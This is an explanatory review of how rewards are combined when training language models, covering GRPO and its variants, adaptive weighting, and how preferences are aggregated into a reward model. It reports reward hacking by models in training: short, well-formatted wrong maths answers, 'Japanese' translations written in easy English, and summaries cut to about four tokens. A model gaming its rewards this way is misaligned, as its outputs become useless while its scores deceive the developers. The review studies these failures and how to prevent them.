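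Because of this normalisation, doubling every weight or adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Only the ratios between the weights matter.

### Different profiles, same total

Write a response's scores for accuracy, format and length as a profile, so that [1, 0, 0] is a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long. With equal weights, a group of four responses might look like this:

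| Profile | Total | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 0] | 1 | 0 |
| [0, 1, 1] | 2 | 1.22 |
| [0, 0, 0] | 0 | −1.22 |

GRPO treats the correct answer and the wrong but well-formatted one the same. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves in general that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's profile only through its weighted sum.

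Any single number produces ties like this. The larger problem here is that training doesn't encourage the only correct answer at all and encourages a wrong answer the most. Doubling the weight on accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1] then tie at 2. A correct answer always beats a wrong one only if the weight on accuracy exceeds the other two weights combined.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

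In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems with these three rewards. They used GRPO with eight sampled responses per problem, each up to 3,000 tokens long. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000.

With equal weights, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, so the model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Once most responses in a group are like this, training has few correct ones to reinforce, which makes recovery difficult.

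After training, Yuan and colleagues tested the models on three sets of competition problems. The scores below are averages over the three sets, out of 100:

| Weights during training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed, double weight on accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
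| More weight on rewards that improved recently | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed equal weights made the model much less accurate, while training with adaptive weights made it more accurate. But the fixed-weight model has the higher equal-weight average across the three criteria, 75.35 to 66.75. A developer who prefers the adaptive model therefore doesn't value the criteria equally, and better training on the equal-weight sum wouldn't have helped. The adaptive model scores higher only if accuracy has more than 2.1 times the weight of each other reward.

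The equal-weight sum was also hard to learn from. Training on it missed policies with a higher equal-weight total. The models in the third and fourth rows beat the equal-weight model on all three criteria, so their total is higher under any positive weights.

Overlap between the rewards probably made the goal worse. A response that reaches 3,000 tokens loses its length reward and usually its format reward too, because it stops before completing the answer. The format and length scores are within a point of each other for every trained model in the table, so finishing within the limit counted almost twice.

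### How the adaptive weights work

At each step, Yuan and colleagues' method sets each reward's weight by multiplying three factors, then rescales the weights to average 1. The first factor is larger when the reward's average is below the average of the others, the second when its scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the third when the reward has stopped improving or is getting worse. In the mathematics experiment, the weight on accuracy rose as the format and length rewards approached their maximum.

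With adaptive weights, each update still uses a weighted sum, but the run as a whole no longer maximises one fixed sum. Giving more weight to a reward with a low average resembles following the gradient of a curved aggregate such as √x + √y. The adaptive weights therefore change the goal as well as how the model learns.

The results come from single runs. The chosen settings gave the highest average accuracy of those tested, and the other settings gave between 54.45 and 59.09, still far above 37.53. Removing any one of the three factors lowered accuracy to about 56 or 57.

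Fixed weights didn't always reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, started with an average accuracy of 8.49. Fixed equal weights raised it to 15.87 and adaptive weights to 18.60. Accuracy was too low at the start to fall much, and the model could improve a lot by learning to finish its answers. The equal-weight averages were almost the same, at 70.49 and 70.97.

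In another experiment, models answered questions from retrieved passages and earned rewards for correctness and citations. With Llama-3.1-8B, fixed weights raised citation quality from 46.81 to 81.00 but correctness only from 33.74 to 37.42. Adaptive weights raised citation quality to 85.39 and correctness to 65.72. Since both scores were higher with adaptive weights, the fixed-weight run had not maximized even its own weighted sum. In one example of a well-cited answer that was still wrong, the passages named the person the question asked about, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent description of a government department and never gave the name.

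### Normalising each reward before adding

A reward that varies much more than another within a group dominates the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71. The result also no longer depends on any reward's units or zero point.

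They tested this on translation into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote some outputs in simple English instead. One of these scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model chose the GRPO-trained model over the untrained one in 35.6% of comparisons, against 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation. The readability score was clearly also faulty, since it gave high marks to text in the wrong language.

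GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same idea and then normalises the combined advantages across the whole training batch. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Under GDPO, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41 before the final normalisation, so passing both tests produces a stronger signal than passing one.

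In the group of four above, GDPO gives [1, 0, 0] an advantage of 0.13 and [0, 1, 0] an advantage of −0.13, because only one response is correct while two have the right format. But [0, 1, 1] still has the highest advantage, 1.87. GDPO also can't separate every tie. If three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel. Liu and colleagues use this example but state that the advantages are not zero.

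Within each group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a pass scores 2.8 more than a fail if one response passes, but 1.9 more if four do. The relative weight of accuracy and format therefore changes from prompt to prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* calls this "implicit reward weighting" and argues that the objectives can still interfere with each other.

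Even so, GDPO often improves several criteria at once. New exchange rates alone wouldn't explain this if training had already been doing as well as it could. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, with five runs per method. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler remedy, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs. With three rewards for programming, GDPO solved about as many problems as GRPO but produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

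Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with fixed equal weights under different algorithms. PPO is an older method that uses a critic.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.53 | 75.35 |
| GDPO | 52.54 | 74.86 |
| PPO | 54.34 | 54.52 |

GDPO gained 15 points of accuracy with almost no drop in the average. PPO was even more accurate, but it did much worse on the measure it was supposed to maximise. A training method that is less effective at maximising a weighted sum can therefore produce a better model if the sum does not accurately reflect the goal.

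### Interference between objectives

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study cases where training improves some objectives while others get worse. They analyse an idealised small update that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where s is the response's total reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average of any reward r changes by about η times the covariance of r and s across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, so r tends to fall when this averaged covariance is negative.

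For a pass-or-fail reward on one prompt, the covariance is positive exactly when responses that pass have a higher average total than those that fail. Suppose half the responses score [0, 1, 1], a quarter score [1, 0, 0] and a quarter score [0, 0, 0], where the first number is accuracy. If every weight is 1, correct responses total 1 and wrong ones average 1.33, so accuracy falls. If the weight on accuracy is raised to 3, correct responses total 3 and wrong ones still average 1.33, so accuracy rises.

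Lu and Jiang compared nine established methods for combining objectives, and one of their own, on three small models. The models solved mathematics problems and were rewarded for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. By their criterion, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective harmed. The model mattered more than the method, since 18 of the 19 runs with interference used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum showed interference.

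To check whether reinforcement learning was simply unstable, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on the sum of all three rewards, so the other rewards caused most of the loss. This doesn't establish which fault was responsible, because some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for shorter and clearer answers. The trade-off was plainly unacceptable in a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The summaries became more faithful to the source, but a summary that short can hardly contain a false statement.

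The covariance rule explains only part of this. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness declined, and its covariance with the total was negative on about 42% of prompts. But accuracy in the mathematics task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.36, although its covariance was almost never negative. The rule describes a single training step and can't predict where a long training run will end. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall when a model gives the best response too little probability, which may be why some models are affected more than others.

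The COVER method raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In the mathematics task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so much of the gain may come from the change in relative weights rather than from easier learning. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summaries.

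### Resolving conflicts between gradients

Another group of methods works on gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that objective fastest. The gradient of a weighted sum of objectives is the weighted sum of their gradients, and moving the parameters in that direction can make one of the objectives worse.

For example, with two parameters, suppose the gradient is (4, 0) for quality and (−1, 1) for brevity. Their average is (1.5, 0.5). For a small step, multiplying each entry of the step by the matching entry of an objective's gradient and adding the products gives the effect on that objective. A step of (1.5, 0.5) therefore improves quality by 6 units and worsens brevity by 1. A step of (0.5, 1) raises the sum more slowly but improves both objectives, quality by 2 and brevity by 0.5.

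Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for steps like this. Their method trains on pairs of responses, with a separate preference label for each objective, and needs no reward model. It starts with the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favours the objective improving least. They limit the correction so that it gives no objective more influence than the developer's weight for that objective.

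In Chen and colleagues' summarisation data, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of pairs. With unequal weights, two methods based on weighted losses generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while Chen and colleagues' method improved both. The safety results were more mixed. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge that prioritised harmlessness preferred their method in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the baseline.

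Chen and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions, any point where the method settles is also a stationary point of the original weighted loss, meaning that no small step improves the loss to first order. The correction can therefore help training reach a better stationary point, but it doesn't replace the developer's goal or fix weights that don't match it.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, rank the objectives by priority instead. Their method builds a set of perpendicular directions from the gradients, starting with the most important objective, and expresses the combined gradient in terms of them. As their equations are written, this step leaves the combined gradient unchanged, because it already lies in the space that those directions span. The next step changes the update by limiting how far it can go in each direction.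 The limits come from gradients for prompts that explicitly ask for complete, accurate and thorough responses.

Mao and colleagues' Qwen3-8B model reached 94.1% completeness and 73.4% accuracy in extracting and explaining terms from product pages. Completeness was 6.5 points higher than with GDPO and 10.5 points higher than with GRPO. But they also corrected biases in the click data and smoothed sparse rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient step.

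Lu and Jiang's experiments suggest that gradient methods don't always prevent interference. Four of the nine established methods they tested work on gradients. With all four, accuracy on both Qwen2.5 models fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. With one, it fell by 0.42. Interference also occurred when the gradients didn't strongly conflict.

### The case for fixed weights

A fixed weighted sum is easy to use. In Hugging Face's library, a developer supplies the reward functions and one weight for each. The weights are explicit exchange rates that other people can inspect and dispute. Anyone with a finished model's average scores can also calculate its total under any other weights without running it again. This is how the comparisons above could separate a misstated goal from a failure to learn. Adaptive weights make the exchange rates depend on the history of the run, and per-group normalisation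 makes them depend on the other responses in the group.

Fixed weights also work well when the rewards tend to rise together. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. Fixed equal weights raised the average score from 57.91 to 78.92, compared with 79.50 for adaptive weights.

Weighted sums also help when users disagree about the weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small set of models can serve all of these users, because a model that is best for one set of weights is nearly best for similar weights. Suppose two rewards run from 0 to 1 and their weights add up to 1. Moving 0.05 of weight from one reward to the other changes any model's total by at most 0.05. The model trained for the old weights is therefore at most 0.1 below the best model for the new ones,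 since its own total may fall by 0.05 while another model's rises by 0.05. Eleven models, trained at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, are enough to give every user a total within 0.1 of the best possible.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm reduces the number of models further. It trains a new model only for weights where it can't show that an existing one is good enough, then removes models that the others make redundant. For the same number of models, it generally came closer to the best totals than evenly spaced or random weights did. The guaranteed maximum number of models grows exponentially with the number of rewards, but the algorithm trains far fewer models than its grid of weights contains.

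A small set of models also helps users who don't know what weights they want. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they expected from a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Comparing a few finished models is easier than guessing the right weights. But the guarantee covers only goals that a weighted sum can express, so a user who wants a balance that isn't optimal under any weights may not find it in the set.

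## Learning one reward from the preferences of many people or principles

Fitting a single reward model to many people's choices combines their preferences without the explicit weights a developer writes down when adding up separate rewards. The result is usually not a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

### How the fit combines people's choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share σ(r₁ − r₂) of raters should prefer response 1 to response 2. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the sum of

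log(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

over all the choices. Suppose the data cover every pair equally and each response can have any reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted rewards then rank responses by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response.

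1. At the minimum, changing one response's reward slightly has no effect on the loss. This requires the response's average predicted share of wins to equal its actual average share, which is its Borda score.
2. A response with reward t has an average predicted share equal to the average of σ(t − r) over the rewards r of all the responses, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. This average rises with t and is the same function for every response.
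3. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

For example, suppose five raters rank three responses from best to worst. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
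| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. The fit predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 60%, as they should.

B wins only because C is in the data, even if C is just a slightly worse rewording of B. Without C, A wins by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar near-duplicates must be. A's three supporters can also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score to 40%. Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which also puts A first.

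*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a formula that shows how the Borda score differs from a sum of utilities. A response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. The score has one term per person, but each term is a function of that person's utility whose shape depends on which other responses are in the data. The function is linear if the person's utilities are spread evenly between their lowest and highest. Even then, each unit of utility counts a tenth as much for someone whose utilities range from 0 to 100 as for someone whose utilities range from 0 to 10.

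### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, or use the space for something else. Suppose 20% of its users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from the information, while the others lose 1 unit. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of users prefer the other response, so it gets the higher reward.

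No other way of fitting these comparisons would solve the problem. If low-income students gained only 2 units, average utility would fall by 0.4, so the other response would have the higher average. Every user would still make the same choices, so the data would be identical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. That noise assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but not in the Pell Grant case, where the cause of the disagreement affects some responses much more than others.

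Noisy choices contain some information about the strength of preferences, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is large. Halpern and colleagues consider utilities from 0 to 1 and raters who choose a response with utility u₁ over one with utility u₂ with probability σ(η(u₁ − u₂)). They report that when η is large, the best response can have at least about η times the average utility of the one that Bradley–Terry picks, and that no rule using one comparison per rater can guarantee a factor below about η/2. Maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes for language models, achieve a factor of about η/2. A maximal lottery chooses responses at random, with probabilities such that no other mixture beats it in an average head-to-head vote.

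The same problem arises when the "voters" are objectives. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range instead of the average. This more cautious ranking reduced the share of cases where the harmful answer won from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

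### The argument for cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback records only which response is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that alignment needs cardinal feedback, even if only one person's preferences matter.

Suppose one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has better style on a second prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical error and the other about style. Their ordinal labels are the same, so any algorithm that uses only those labels must recommend the same model to both, which will be the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum also object to inferring strength of preference from how often people choose a response. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and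 safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

Five raters said how much they would pay for the better response in each pair, giving over 25,000 answers in total. Choosing a response and naming an amount took them 6–10% longer than only choosing. The reward is then fitted to minimize the squared error between these amounts and the differences in reward.

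In one experiment, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts raters said they would pay favoured the model that the rater preferred in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. In a full training run, the two methods favoured the preferred response in new pairs about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the amount raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, as expected if it concentrates on what matters more. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on choices. These results are encouraging, but the payments were hypothetical.

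Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising one developer's preferences rather than aggregating across people, but fitting a reward with squared error can also aggregate preferences. The number that minimises the total squared distance from a set of values is their average, so if every rater values every pair, the fitted reward ranks responses by the sum of the raters' stated values. This is a weighted sum, and someone still has to choose its weights by choosing the units for each rater's values, as with Harsanyi's theorem. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which stops one rater's large numbers from dominating but also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

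Besides money, additional comparisons from each rater can provide information about strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater instead of one can be enough to identify the different types of rater in a population. A developer could then maximise whichever aggregate of the types' utilities seemed right.

### Two meanings of "linear"

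A reward can be linear in people's utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them, or linear in a response's features, which are numbers that describe the response. In a language model, these features are typically the thousands of numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and the reward model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A reward that is linear in features need not be a weighted sum of anyone's utilities.

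Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study how to learn one reward from many voters' preferences, using a model they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of features x. Each voter has a list of weights v, called a direction, and prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of features, v·x. The learned reward is θ·x, where θ is another direction. The voters can be people, or principles such as "prefer the less toxic response". Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, think the model suits principles better, because a handful of principles will often agree, while a large group of people rarely will.

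The basic requirement is unanimity: if every voter prefers one response to another, so must the reward. A weighted sum of the voters' directions, with nonnegative weights that aren't all zero, always meets it. Let x now be the difference in features between two responses. If vᵢ·x is positive for every voter i, then

θ·x = w₁(v₁·x) + … + wₙ(vₙ·x)

is positive too.

The converse holds if unanimity must apply to every possible difference x. If θ is not a sum of this kind, Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives a difference x for which every vᵢ·x is at least zero but θ·x is negative. If there is also some difference z that every voter strictly prefers, adding a small enough multiple of z to x gives a difference that every voter strictly prefers but θ still scores as negative, which violates unanimity. So the reward must be a weighted sum of the voters' directions,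 unless there is no difference that every voter strictly prefers. This is close to Harsanyi's theorem, with differences between responses in place of lotteries.

### A fit that overrules everyone

When each response can be assigned any reward, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first beats any other response at least as often as the second does, so its Borda score is higher. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can violate unanimity when the reward must be linear in features.

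Suppose the two features are detail and accuracy. Two thirds of the voters have the direction (1, 1), so they want both. The rest have the direction (−1, 0), so they want less detail and don't care about accuracy. They compare three responses:

- a = (2, 1)
- b = (1, 1)
- c = (0, 0)

The first group ranks the responses a, b, c, and the second ranks them c, b, a. Response b beats c with two thirds of the votes, and response a beats b by the same margin, so the fitted reward for b is exactly halfway between those for a and c. Moving from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of accuracy, while moving from b to a adds only one unit of detail. Both moves must raise the reward equally, so accuracy gets a weight of zero and the fitted direction is a multiple of (1, 0).

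A weighted sum of the voters' directions is (w₁ − w₂, w₁), so it can never give detail more weight than accuracy. The fitted reward is not such a sum, so it ranks some pairs opposite to how every voter ranks them. For instance, a response at (−1, 2) is less detailed and more accurate than c. Both groups prefer it, scoring it 1 and c 0, but the fitted reward ranks it below c.

This pair wasn't in the data, so it might seem that asking about it would solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that it need not. They add a near-copy of each response, and the fit stays close to (1, 0) if the copies are close enough to the originals. If the copy of c differs from it by a tiny multiple of (−1, 2), every voter prefers the copy and the reward still ranks it lower. (The shift in their published proof is one that the (1, 1) voters would not actually prefer, but this one works.)

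Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by a limit on the overall size of θ. The limit arises because voters disagree about most pairs of responses, so large differences in reward are penalized. Within this limit, pairs have the most influence on θ when their responses are far apart or when the differences between them point in a common direction. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has almost no influence.

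### More flexible rewards and better data

A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two if the size of their parameters has a suitable finite limit. Both results hold with only two features and three voters. The counterexamples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with 14 for polynomials of degree 3. A flexible enough model can therefore satisfy unanimity on any one of these datasets, but it will fail on a larger one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks used in language models. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real reward models fail.

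Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Suppose the differences between compared responses point evenly in every direction and all have the same length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss then respects unanimity on every possible pair, as long as at least two voters have different directions. With this data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's direction. If θ ranked some difference x opposite to every voter, turning θ towards x by the right amount, without changing its length, would reduce its angle to every voter's direction. Every voter's loss would fall, so θ couldn't have been the best fit. By the argument from Farkas's lemma, the fitted reward is then a weighted sum of the voters' directions whenever they all agree on something.

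Both conditions on the data matter, because evenly spread directions aren't enough if some differences are longer than others. A developer can rescale every difference to the same length before calculating the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy haven't yet shown how many comparisons it would take.

Even with ideal data, the fitted reward can go against a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of votes come from one direction and 49% from another, majority rule requires the reward to follow the first direction completely, then switch completely to the second if two percentage points of the vote move. A weighted sum can instead shift gradually as the votes change.

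### Fitting the agreements directly

Instead of minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, the rule considers only responses that a linear reward could place there without violating unanimity, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. If some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule's ranking does too. But the rule assumes that each voter's ranking is linear in the features, which developers can't easily check.

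Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. Their method gives each response a linear reward plus an individual correction. The corrected rewards must agree with every unanimous preference and with the majority on other pairs. When majorities form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the method drops a few of those other pairs. It uses a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, to make the corrections as small as possible. New responses have no corrections, so only the linear part is useful after training. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong or nearly wrong.

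They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial used 500 elections, or 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the linear part ranked the wrong way:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
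|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Also penalising wrong pairs | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second version cut errors by 16 percentage points and took about a quarter of the time that Bradley–Terry did. The errors were measured on the pairs used for fitting, so they don't show how well the reward would rank new statements. Most of the improvement is also in agreement with majorities, which Bradley–Terry isn't designed to maximise. The new method penalises a wrong answer on a 3–2 vote as heavily as one on a 5–0 vote, so it uses even less information about strength of preference than Bradley–Terry does. In the Pell Grant example, it would favour the option preferred by the 80%.

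### Is aggregation the right aim?

All these methods assume that an AI system serving many people should satisfy some aggregate of their preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that aim. They argue that the preferences people report may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that maximising an aggregate is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport their preferences. They also think that current training confuses a rater's judgement that a response is less harmful, which applies one norm, with a preference for that response all things considered.

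Tan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A tutor and a legal assistant could then follow different standards, and no single system would have to satisfy all of humanity's preferences.

Halpern and colleagues' survey suggests that a developer who fits a single reward to people who disagree is aggregating their preferences, even if that isn't the aim. Negotiating shared standards doesn't avoid this if training still uses one reward. If people agree that a tutor should be both encouraging and accurate, some responses will still be more encouraging but less accurate than others. The standards then take the place of voters, and, as Ge and colleagues describe, a fitted reward can rank one response above another that is better on every standard. Training separate models for different groups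 or individuals reduces the need to aggregate, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce what people already believe.

The definition of a fair agreement can also depend on preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea that AI systems should follow principles people would agree to after fair deliberation. It assumes that the purpose of such an agreement is mutual benefit, which it defines in terms of people's preferences or welfare, "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way".

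*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, agrees with Tan and colleagues that matching preferences is the wrong goal. But it objects that a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. It proposes a floor of properties that no AI system may violate, whatever people prefer, with room for disagreement above it. This floor is a constraint, so a weighted sum generally can't express it. Someone also has to set the floor, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines such limits and whether those limits suppress some groups' views more than others'.
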